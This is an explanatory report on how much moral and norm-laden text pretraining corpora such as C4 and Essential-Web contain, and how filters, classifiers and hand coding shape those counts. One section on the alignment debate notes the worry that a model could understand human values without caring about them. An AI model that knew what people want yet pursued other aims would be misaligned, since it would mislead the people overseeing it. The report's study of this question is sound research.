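# Measuring how much moral and norm-laden content pretraining corpora contain

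## What is being counted, and why it matters

A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models read text in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of such predictions, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but needs further training to behave as an assistant.

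People wrote most of the text in pretraining corpora, and in it they praised, blamed, forgave and gave advice. Researchers can try to measure how much of a corpus consists of such material, for instance by coding samples by hand or by counting moral words. Their estimates differ widely, largely because they do not all count the same thing.

### From web crawl to training text

Most pretraining text comes from the web. The nonprofit Common Crawl collects copies of web pages and gives the resulting archive away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) puts the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes. More than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl.

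The Common Crawl organization says that its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, although writers often describe it as a copy of the internet. A count made on Common Crawl text therefore measures what one crawler collected, which may differ a good deal from what people write in general, and even more from what they say.

Before training models, developers filter the raw archive, which is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse. The steps that Baack lists recur across corpora. Developers keep pages in the language they want, most often English. They drop pages with certain words in the address or the text, and they apply crude rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Many also filter for quality with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It compares each page with a reference collection such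 as Wikipedia and discards pages that are too different. Developers also remove duplicates, then usually add smaller collections chosen for their quality, such as books and scientific papers.

Any of these steps can change how much moral content survives, in a direction that is hard to guess. To make C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a filtered set of English web pages, Google researchers removed every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. The list targets pornography, but the filter also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities and presumably some sober arguments about sexual ethics. The research group EleutherAI built its own filtered crawl, Pile-CC, using pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times as its standard of quality, which ties the choice of text to the tastes of one website's users. A figure for the raw crawl, C4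 or Pile-CC therefore does not carry over to the other two.

The corpora are also very large. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need nearly 90,000 years to finish. Nobody can check such a corpus by hand, so every figure about its contents comes from a sample, an automatic tool, or both.

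### The density claim and the objection to it

The amount of moral and norm-laden content in pretraining corpora matters because an argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, depends on it. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, responds to an old worry in the field that human values are too intricate for anyone to write down for a machine. It argues that nobody has to. In its account, a model learns these values while learning to predict text, since "there is ample data to learn them from (humans love to discuss values!)".

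The remark is part of a broader argument that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge points out that a reward model, the component that scores a language model's answers in later training, is often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. If judging is easier and pretraining text contains many judgments to learn from, a model should come to understand values early and with few extra resources.

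Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The essay also argues that values are easy to learn, and Mikhail Samin quotes its central lines on this in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). Belrose and Pope reason that because almost everyone in a society shares and understands its values, those values "cannot be very complex" and must be "simple enough to be learned by children within a few years".

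In those lines, Belrose and Pope appeal to the simplicity of values, while Millidge appeals to the abundance of text about them. If values are simple, a modest number of examples might be enough to learn them from, so a low count would barely weaken Belrose and Pope's argument. Millidge's argument depends on there being a lot of text, but it is unclear how low a count would have to be to refute it, because Millidge gives no number for "ample".

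Critics mostly accept that the corpora contain this text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objects in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that the essay conflates two claims. Soares writes that an AI's ability to work out what humans want "was never under dispute", and that whether it will care is a separate question and "the hard bit". The reasoning is that training will correct a model with a false picture of what people approve of, because it will predict their writing badly, but a model with an accurate picture can predict equally well whether or not it cares about anyone. *If AIs are trained on human data*, an entry on the website for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. It accepts that human text makes humanlike concepts more salient to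 an AI, but argues that "this doesn't help much", because drives loosely connected with kindness can still fall far short of what people mean by the word.

Pope replied under Soares's post that Soares had misread the essay. He and Belrose had meant that human values are easy to internalize and connect to decisions, as well as easy to know, so a model would become aligned before it became capable enough to be dangerous. One reader answered that the essay's examples showed models evaluating actions morally, which is not the same as caring about morality. Millidge leaves open which values developers should instill and admits that he does not fully understand how training would instill them.

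A count of moral text cannot settle that dispute, because it tests only the premise that models have a lot of such text to learn from. Experiments are needed to show whether the text changes what a model does, and the early results are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI shifted the finished model's alignment, while OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of training on alignment documents faded in situations unlike those documents.

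### Five things a count might target

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit without good reason, and people write about it. "Moral content" could refer to at least five different things in their writing.

- A moral topic is a subject on which people argue about right and wrong, whether or not the text itself takes a position: "The tribunal will hear the deposit case on Tuesday."
- An explicit moral judgment declares an act, person or practice good or bad: "Keeping a family's deposit out of spite is cruel."
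- Thin moral language consists of general words of approval or blame that name no particular moral concern: "That was just wrong, and he ought to know it."
- A report of what others believe describes a moral view without adopting it: "Most of the tenants think a landlord owes them an explanation."
- Conduct can show a norm without naming it: "When she saw that he had refunded forty dollars too much, she took the bus back and returned it."

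These overlap. "That was just wrong" is both an explicit judgment and a piece of thin language, but a tool that searches only for words of harm or unfairness will miss it. A tool that searches for "wrong" and "right" will find it, but will also match "the wrong bus" and "the right-hand drawer". The sentence about the tribunal contains no judgment, and a topic classifier may file it under law or housing, where nobody looking for ethics would search.

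Reports of belief raise a different difficulty, because an opinion poll or an anthropologist's account of a feud can be full of moral words while the writer takes no side. Such reports may be as useful as sermons for learning what people value, so a count made for that purpose can include them. But a study of which values a corpus endorses should not count them together with sermons.

The story of the returned forty dollars is the most awkward case. It contains no moral words, but to predict how it continues, a model needs some grasp that people are expected to return money that isn't theirs and that others think well of them when they do. If much of what people value is expressed this way, every count of moral vocabulary underestimates moral content, perhaps by a wide margin. But the category has no clear boundary. Almost any account of people dealing with one another shows some standard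 of conduct, even if only queueing or saying thank you, so a coder who applied the category broadly could mark most of the fiction in a corpus.

Two broader terms help separate these cases. Explicit moral content is text that calls an act, person or practice right, wrong, fair, cruel and so on. Norm-laden text states, applies, disputes or shows a standard of conduct, with or without moral words. It is a much larger category and much harder to count. Millidge's argument works just as well if models learn values from stories in which nobody discusses them, though his remark about people loving to discuss values brings explicit moral content to mind.

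A high count on any of these targets also does not show which values the corpus contains. A post that praises the persecution of a minority as just and deserved counts as explicit moral content, and so does a plea for mercy.

### Four ways to state the amount

Even with the target fixed, "how much" can be measured in several ways, so a percentage is close to meaningless without its unit and denominator. If twenty out of a hundred web pages of 1,000 tokens each contain a single moral sentence of 25 tokens, the share of documents with moral content is 20%, but the share of tokens is 0.5% (500 out of 100,000). If the coder marks only pages that are mainly about a moral question, the share of documents drops to zero.

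The absolute amount of moral text is a separate question from its share. If just 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were moral text, that would still be 15 billion tokens, or about 85 years of reading day and night at the speed assumed above. No one has learned morality from anywhere near that much writing. Moral text can therefore make up a small share of a corpus and still be plentiful enough to learn from. Share and amount can even move in opposite directions. If 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token raw crawl is moral text, and a quality filter keeps a tenth of the crawl but half of its moral text, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.5% while the amount falls from 100 billion tokens to 50 billion.

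It is not obvious whether the share or the total amount of such content matters more for a model. The density claim, read literally, is about share, since density means amount per unit of text. The argument that there is ample data to learn from seems to depend only on the amount. Share might still matter if a model learns less from rare material because it also has to predict everything else, but a count alone cannot show whether this happens.

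The other three quantities don't measure variety. Fifteen billion tokens could cover millions of different situations, or they could mostly repeat the same few arguments about politics and parking in different words. Deduplication removes exact and near copies, but not separately written complaints about the same thing. A model that has to judge unfamiliar cases presumably gains more from a wide range of situations than from repetition. Variety is also harder to measure, because someone first has to decide when two situations are the same.

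### Moral foundations theory

Much of the research that counts moral language borrows its categories from moral foundations theory, a social psychology theory that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004 and later developed with Jesse Graham and others. It holds that moral judgment grows out of several distinct intuitive concerns, prepared by evolution and shaped differently by each culture. The usual list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called sanctity in some versions). Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth. "Fair" can mean that everyone gets the same or that people get what they have earned, so two colleagues arguing over how to divide a bonus may both appeal to fairness while wanting opposite things. A 2023 revision of the theory's main questionnaire therefore replaced fairness with equality and proportionality, for a total of six concerns. Text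 counts that use the older list put both meanings of fairness in one category.

Some studies find that the structure of the original questionnaire is not consistent across cultures or between religious and non-religious people. The theory's proponents treat the list of foundations as open to revision, and honesty and ownership are among the candidates for addition. A tool built on the foundations detects the concerns on that list, so it can miss a passage about a broken promise, and it has no natural category for thin moral language.

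### How a measuring tool goes wrong

Any tool that labels text, whether a word list or a trained classifier, flags some text that lacks the property being measured and misses some that has it. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100,000 sentences, 1,000 are moral judgments. A tool flags 900 of those, but it also mistakenly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
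| Prevalence | Share of all units that have the property | 1,000 of 100,000, or 1% |
| Recall | Share of units with the property that the tool flags | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of units without the property that the tool correctly leaves unflagged | 94,050 of 99,000, or 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged units that really have the property | 900 of 5,850, or about 15% |

In a sample of 100,000 sentences, 1% of which are moral, even a tool with 90% recall and 95% specificity flags 5.85% of the sentences, and about five in six of its flags are wrong. Because moral sentences are so rare, a 5% error rate on the 99,000 ordinary sentences produces 4,950 false flags, far more than the 1,000 moral sentences in the sample.

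Precision also depends on how common moral judgments are in the text. A judgment forum is an online forum, such as Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers say who was in the wrong. If half of 100,000 sentences from such a forum are moral judgments, the same tool would flag 45,000 sentences correctly and 2,500 by mistake, for a precision of about 95%. A precision figure from text rich in moral argument is therefore a poor predictor of the tool's precision on a web crawl. Recall and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, though they too can shift when the style of the text changes.

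Missed sentences and false flags can cancel out. If a tool finds only 500 of the 1,000 moral sentences but wrongly flags 500 others, its total is exactly right, even though half of its flags are false. The flagged share equals the prevalence whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are low. A tool can therefore be good enough for estimating the amount of moral content but useless for picking out the moral passages, or the reverse.

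All four terms depend on someone being able to tell which sentences have the property. In practice, human coders decide, and they disagree, especially about cases like the returned forty dollars.

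## Catalogues of web corpora by source, topic and format

The easiest way to find out what a corpus contains is to catalogue it by recording where each page came from, what it is about and what kind of page it is. Researchers have done this for several large web corpora, usually to find harmful text or to raise benchmark scores. The main catalogues have no category for moral judgment. They do have categories such as politics, religion and personal blogs, but adding a few of these together would not reliably measure the moral share of the corpus.

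### The early audits

Google researchers introduced C4 in 2020 but published only the scripts for building it, which cost thousands of dollars to run. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put finished copies online and, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), provided some of the first documentation of a corpus this size. C4 comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and contains 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Google's patent search supplied more tokens than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 come from patent offices that require a language other than English, so many of these are probably machine translations. Wikipedia, newspapers such as the *New York Times*, scientific publishers and a stock-tips site are also among the 25 largest sources.

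A list of sources is a poor guide to a corpus's moral content. Patents contain almost none, but a newspaper publishes editorials, obituaries, court reports and football scores under one web address.

A source's share also depends on whether it is measured in the text collected or the text used in training. Dodge and colleagues put filtered Common Crawl at 60% of GPT-3's training data, while Baack puts it at more than 80%. Both figures can be right, because the crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens that OpenAI collected, but during training OpenAI drew on some smaller collections, such as Wikipedia, more often than their size would suggest. A catalogue of the collected text may therefore be rather different from the mix used to train the model.

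Dodge and colleagues came closest to measuring attitudes when they counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles, so the attitudes in a corpus depend a good deal on its sources. Tone is only a rough proxy for moral judgment, since praise for a restaurant presumably counts as much as praise for someone's honesty.

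Other audits measured harmful content. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found hate speech and adult content in Common Crawl. Elazar and colleagues (2024) built *What's In My Big Data?*, a tool for searching very large corpora, and used it to study how common toxic text, duplicates and personal information are. Some of this is moral content of a kind, since calling a minority vermin is an explicit judgment. But a count of harmful text cannot replace a count of moral text, because pornography contains few judgments and a toxicity detector should not flag moral text such as a eulogy or a plea for fair wages.

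### What the C4 blocklist removed

The audit of C4 bears directly on norms in one respect, because Dodge and colleagues also examined text excluded from the corpus. They compared the finished corpus with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist of obscenities.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

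The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one. In stories, interview transcripts and long comment threads, people often interact at length and say what they think of those interactions. The blocklist may therefore have removed more norm-laden text from C4 than the 8% figure suggests, though Dodge and colleagues did not measure this.

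The researchers used an algorithm to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics, and the removed pages included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, which are arguments about what society should allow. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. In a sample of 50 pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. This small sample suggests that most of the removed pages on these subjects were what the list was meant to catch, but a substantial minority were not.

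The filter also removed pages in some dialects of English at higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely dialect using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages are in White-aligned English and 0.07% are in African American English.

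The blocklist does not explain most of that imbalance. If it removed 42% of pages in African American English and the remainder make up 0.07% of C4, such pages made up only about 0.11% before filtering. Either the dialect was already very rare in the crawl, or a model trained on tweets seldom recognizes it in longer prose. Dialect is also not a reliable guide to an author's race, because a Black columnist writing standard newspaper English would count as White-aligned. Still, if people in some communities argue about conduct mainly in their own dialect, C4 contains very little of what they say.

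### Sorting pages by topic and format

Website names become less useful for cataloguing a corpus as it grows. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl and counted 18,500 site names with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. Nobody can inspect that many sites, so they built WebOrganizer, a system that sorts individual pages.

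The researchers first drew up two lists of 24 categories each, one for a page's topic and one for its format. A recipe on a cook's personal website, for example, has food as its topic and tutorial as its format. The lists started from existing schemes such as Curlie, a volunteer-run web directory. The researchers then had Meta's Llama 3.1, a large language model with 405 billion parameters, sort sample pages into draft categories. They reviewed its choices and reworded or merged the categories that caused trouble. Mathematics went under science and technology, and philosophy went under literature with linguistics and literary criticism. Comment sections and discussion forums became a single format because models had trouble telling them apart.

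The 405-billion-parameter model was too expensive to run on the whole sample, so Wettig and colleagues had it label 100,000 pages for each list. For every page, it received the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text and five worked examples. It chose the single best category from options shuffled each time, so that their position would not sway the result.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with 140 million parameters, to reproduce these labels, a technique known as distillation. They trained it first on a million labels from a smaller version of Llama, then on 80,000 from the large version. They used the other 20,000 pages to check the results.

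The small model agreed with the large one on topic for 93.5% of the pages used for checking and on format for 91.8%. Agreement was 87.1% for its worst topic and 80.5% for its worst format. These figures somewhat overstate the small model's performance because Wettig and colleagues counted only pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. That excluded 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats, presumably the most ambiguous ones. The large model also changed its answer on 2% to 3% of the confident pages when the researchers shuffled the options and examples. Accuracy here means agreement with Llama, the large model, so if Llama tends to classify sermons about elections as politics, the small model will do the same and be counted as correct.

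Finally, Wettig and colleagues ran the small model over all 200 billion tokens. It assigned each page one topic and one format, and all of the page's tokens count towards both. A 2,000-word page about a church fête with one paragraph on charity therefore adds its full length to the religion total.

### Adding up the topics that sound moral

Four of the 24 topics look like natural places to find people discussing conduct.

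- Politics, which includes social issues and activism, makes up 7.9% of tokens.
- Religion, which includes spirituality, makes up 4.8%.
- Social life, meaning family, friends, relationships and community, makes up 4.8%.
- Crime and law makes up 3.1%.

Together they account for 20.6% of the corpus, or about 41 billion of the 200 billion tokens. Adding literature (4.9%) to capture the philosophy it contains would bring the total to 25.5%, but most of the added text would not be philosophy.

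One could start from formats instead. Personal blogs are the largest format by far, at 22.9% of tokens. Comment sections, which include sites like Reddit, make up 8.3%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Together, these three formats, in which ordinary people write about their own lives and opinions, make up 32.0% of tokens.

Adding the two totals would double-count some documents, such as blog posts about religion, that belong to both. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, with a score of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that either label determines the other. If they were fully independent, the share of tokens with at least one of the four topics or three formats would be 1 − (0.794 × 0.680), or about 46%. An analyst using the same corpus and labels could therefore report 20.6%, 25.5%, 32% or 46%, depending on which categories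 they counted as moral.

None of these numbers is an upper or a lower bound on norm-laden text. Let *a* be the norm-laden share of the tokens inside the four topics, and *b* the norm-laden share of the tokens outside them. The norm-laden share of the whole corpus, *p*, is then

*p* = 0.206*a* + 0.794*b*.

WebOrganizer supplies the two weights but no information about *a* or *b*. If a quarter of the text inside the four topics and a twentieth of the text outside them were norm-laden, *p* would be about 9%, far below 20.6%, and over two fifths of the norm-laden text would lie outside the four topics. If the rates were instead three quarters and a fifth, *p* would be about 31%, well above 20.6%. These rates are hypothetical, but nothing in the catalogue rules out either pair.

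The value of *a* must be below 1 because the four topics include tables of election results, times of Sunday services, lists of wedding venues and announcements that a court has moved. Even in an editorial on tax, much of the text is about figures.

The other weight matters more, because most of the corpus lies outside the four topics and people judge each other in that text too. Text about the landlord who kept a tenant's deposit would most likely fall under home and hobbies, which covers renting. WebOrganizer's rules put fraud trials and human resources under finance and business, celebrity scandals under entertainment, and mental health under health. An argument about whether a striker dived to win a penalty belongs under sports. These five topics make up 35.3% of tokens, considerably more than the four that sound moral. A modest rate of norm-laden text in them would contribute as much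 as a high rate in religion.

The rules classify pages written in a literary style by the topic of their contents, so a novel's chapter about a first date counts as social life. Some stories that show norms without naming them therefore fall within the four topics, while others are spread across the remaining topics, depending on their plots. The format list has a category for creative writing, but it holds only 1.9% of tokens.

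### How quality filters change the mix

The 200 billion tokens are what remained of about 1.6 trillion after cleaning and deduplication. Many developers then apply a quality filter, and Wettig and colleagues tested two well-known ones. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model trained to imitate Llama's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter compares word patterns on a page with those in a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 but also includes posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

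In each case the researchers kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens (15% of the corpus), then checked which topics and formats remained.

| Share of tokens (%) | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
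| **These four topics** | **20.6** | **20.1** | **25.8** |
| Literature (includes philosophy) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter barely changes the combined share of the four topics, but it cuts the share of social life by almost three quarters and raises that of religion by more than two thirds. Counted in tokens, it keeps about 25% of the text on religion and only 4% of the text on family, friends and relationships. It also roughly halves the share of comment sections and doubles that of nonfiction writing (essays, editorials, memoirs and similar work by professional writers), so it favours professional writing about conduct over informal discussion of it.

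The DCLM filter has the opposite effect. The four topics rise to 25.8%, with nearly all of the increase coming from politics. Comment sections grow by half, creative writing almost triples, and personal blogs grow a little. This may be partly because the filter's reference collection includes Reddit posts, which resemble pages where people explain things to one another. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore end up with corpora in which moral content takes quite different forms, even though both would describe their corpus as high-quality web text.

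Both filters remove most of the text on the four topics, reducing about 41 billion tokens to 6.0 billion with FineWeb-Edu's filter or 7.7 billion with DCLM's. Developers who start with more raw text can keep more on every topic. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* offers the full FineWeb-Edu dataset in two versions, a strict one with 1.3 trillion tokens and a more lenient one with 5.4 trillion. The shares in the table come from keeping the top 15% of one sample, and would differ somewhat at other cut-offs.

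The table also doesn't show how the filters select pages within a topic. To measure the effect of this selection, Wettig and colleagues built training sets with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered ones, but chose pages within each category at random. Models trained on the FineWeb-Edu imitation achieved 84% of that filter's average gain on benchmarks, while those trained on the DCLM imitation achieved only 35%. The DCLM filter's benefit must therefore come largely from which pages it picks within each category.

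Even for FineWeb-Edu, the imitation changed the text much less than the filter did. Wettig and colleagues measured each trained model's perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, on pages from the unfiltered corpus. It was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for one trained on the FineWeb-Edu imitation and 14.7 for one trained on the filter's actual output. So the filtered pages differ from ordinary ones in ways that the 24 topics and 24 formats do not capture. The remaining 1.3% on social life could be mainly articles on child development, with the quarrels removed, and the table would be the same.

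Developers can also set the mix of topics directly, and the mix they choose depends heavily on their goal. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes, then used the results to predict the best mix for each of two benchmarks. The predicted mix contained 0.1% social life for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and 6.1% for HellaSwag, which tests commonsense by asking how a description of an everyday situation continues. Tuning a corpus for exam questions alone would therefore remove nearly all the text about family and friends, but this would hardly show in the four-topic total, which was about 19% in both mixes.

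### Looking up ethics as a subject

Twenty-four topics are too few for ethics to have its own category. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) uses a much finer scheme on a much larger corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Essential AI, the company behind the project, labelled every document in 12 ways, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and the education a reader would need.

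Essential AI's *Essential-Web* labels documents by subject using the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey Decimal system. The first digit gives a broad field, and further digits narrow it down. In the list that accompanies the data, 1 stands for philosophy and 2 for religion. Ethics is 170 in Dewey's system, so a researcher could in principle extract every document whose code begins with 17. A document can also have a second subject code, which suits a page on the ethics of organ donation, for example. The dataset also labels page types, including WebOrganizer's formats, so a short query could count the personal blogs that have ethics as a subject.

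Hojel and colleagues report that mathematics makes up about 0.5% of documents, but they give no share for ethics or religion. Those shares could be calculated from public data, including a trillion-token sample that they have released already divided by two-digit code. For religion, the nearest published figure is Wettig and colleagues' 4.8% of tokens. Their scheme groups ethics with literary criticism, so it gives no separate figure for ethics.

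How far such a count could be trusted depends partly on the labels. As in WebOrganizer, a large model labelled a sample, here about 100 million documents, and a small model with half a billion parameters learned to imitate it. Hojel and colleagues then compared the small model's labels on 2,017 random documents with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa,

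κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is how often two labellers agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The small model scored 0.88 on the first digit, 0.81 on two digits and 0.63 on three. So the two-digit code for ethics should be fairly dependable, and the finer divisions within it (174 is professional ethics, for example) much less so. These are averages across all subjects, however, and ethics may be harder than most because it turns up in the middle of other subjects.

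To justify using models as the standard, Hojel and colleagues also asked six people to label 1,150 documents by subject, page type, depth of reasoning and level of education. Each document went to three of the six. Averaged over the four kinds of label, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and one of two strong models. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people. The models may give something like a consensus answer while each person errs differently, or the six people may have rushed. Either way, people disagree a good deal about how to classify web pages, even when the labels don't concern morality.

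The researchers had a better test for the mathematics code. They picked 42 websites that they had checked by hand and found to be almost entirely mathematical, and the small model had given the code to 97.6% of the pages. They ran a similar test for programming, but not for ethics. A test on trusted ethics websites, such as philosophy encyclopedias and bioethics journals, would probably give good results, but it would only show that the model recognizes ethics as an academic subject.

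Most moral judgment on the web appears in text that a librarian would not classify as ethics. Dewey's scheme places Christian moral teaching under religion, at 241, and etiquette under the social sciences, at 395. A furious post about a brother who missed their mother's funeral has no obvious place in the scheme, and would probably end up under family life or death customs. Only a small part of the post discusses a moral principle, but almost every line shows what the writer thinks a son owes his mother. A count of documents under code 17, ethics, would be a useful measure of how much a corpus discusses ethics as a topic, but it would almost certainly be far too low as an estimate of norm-laden text.

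### From 248 billion documents to 23.6 billion

To build Essential-Web, Hojel and colleagues started with 101 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and removed 90.5% of the documents in five stages. They estimated some of the removal rates on a subset of the data.

| Stage | Share removed at this stage | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | – | 248.4 billion |
| Exact copies within a snapshot | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
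| Exact copies across all snapshots | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Near copies within a snapshot | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |
| Language filter, which keeps English | 50.8% | 34.8 billion |
| Quality filters | 32.1% | 23.6 billion |

The share of distinct text lost is smaller than 90.5%, because about 79% of the removed documents were exact or near copies. More than half of these duplicated another document in the same snapshot. Another 16% of the removed documents failed the language filter, and only 5% failed the quality filters. The corpus keeps about a third of the 70.5 billion documents that remained after the copies were removed.

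Deduplication can change the share of moral text in a corpus. A much-copied page, such as a famous speech or a set of commandments, may appear thousands of times in the raw crawl but only a handful of times after deduplication. Counting after deduplication comes closer to measuring how much distinct moral text there is, because a raw count also reflects how often people republish it. The deduplicated count is the relevant one for a model trained on the deduplicated corpus.

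The quality rules are crude. They discard documents that have fewer than 50 words or a lot of repetition. They also discard pages with more than ten words from a list of obscenities, whereas C4 dropped pages with even one. An angry but serious argument about abortion or prostitution is therefore much more likely to be kept than under C4's rule.

### Whose norms the English half contains

About half of the documents in Common Crawl are in English after deduplication, judging by the language filter Hojel and colleagues used, which removed 50.8% of them. The share depends on the filter's threshold. Hojel and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.6 for English, and exempted some pages of mathematics and code. C4's filter required a probability of at least 0.99, which probably removed more of the pages that mix languages. The English share of tokens will differ from the share of documents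 if English pages are longer or shorter than others.

C4 and Essential-Web are meant to contain only English, and the 200 billion tokens behind WebOrganizer's shares also come from an English collection, so 4.8% is the share of religion in cleaned English web text. The shares of religion, family matters and politics could be much higher or lower in Arabic, Hindi or Portuguese pages. A claim that web text is full of human values, if based on these catalogues, is supported only by evidence from the English half of the crawl.

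Most of the pages in C4 were written within a single decade. Dodge and colleagues took a million web addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, first recorded them. It had records for about 65%. From these, they estimate that 92% of the pages were written between 2011 and 2019, though the true share is probably a little lower because pages can be older than their first record. Attitudes to smoking, divorce or hitting children from before the web will therefore appear in C4 mainly where later writers describe them.

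C4 is even more lopsided geographically. Dodge and colleagues also traced 175,000 of its URLs to the countries where they were hosted, and 51.3% were in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had only 3.4% as many URLs as the United States. The Philippines had 0.1% as many, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%.

A server's location is an imperfect guide to where a page's author lives. A newspaper in Lagos may well rent space in a data centre in Virginia, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance, perhaps greatly. But even if the true number of Nigerian pages were a hundred times higher, they would make up less than 2% of the sample. On questions where these societies tend to differ, such as what adult children owe their parents, most of the norm-laden text counted in C4 would probably be American.

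## Hand-coded samples of everyday speech and posts

Measuring how much moral content a text contains requires people to read at least a sample of it, because automatic tools often disagree. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) ran three sentiment tools on the same Reddit posts, and the share that each labelled negative ranged from 20% to 64%. Researchers therefore usually treat the judgments of trained people as the standard and score word lists and classifiers against them. The most useful hand-coded count for this report covers recordings of everyday speech rather than web pages.

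### What coders look for

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) includes an updated coding guide based on moral foundations theory. The guide gives all coders the same instructions for labelling text. They first decide whether the writer is expressing a moral attitude, emotion or judgment, or raising a moral issue. If so, they choose from ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. Praise for a patient nurse would count as care, and a complaint about a rigged raffle would count as cheating.

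Under this guide, a text can be moral without containing any moral words. For example, a sports fan's promise to stick with a team whether it wins or loses every game counts as loyalty. Human coders can therefore catch some norm-laden text that a search for "right" and "wrong" would miss. But they have to judge what the author is expressing, so a bare announcement that a tribunal will hear a deposit case should not count. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether to count a text about a woman who takes the bus back to return forty dollars.

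Because coders disagree, researchers usually give each text to several of them and keep a label if most chose it. A majority vote protects against one person's odd reading, but not against a bias the coders share. Trager and colleagues' five coders were all graduate students, and on the whole they leaned liberal and came from richer households than average.

A majority vote also discards anything that only one coder noticed. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) argues that human coders systematically miss moral content. An independent expert reviewed posts in which AI models had found much more moral content than the coders had, and sided with the models in most cases. This shows that coders miss some moral content, but not how much they miss overall, because the expert saw only posts chosen for this kind of disagreement.

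### Agreement when almost nothing is moral

If 95% of texts are non-moral, two coders who label everything "non-moral" without reading it will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, the statistic used to check Essential-Web's labels, corrects for chance agreement, but it can be low even for careful coders when one label is much more common than the others.

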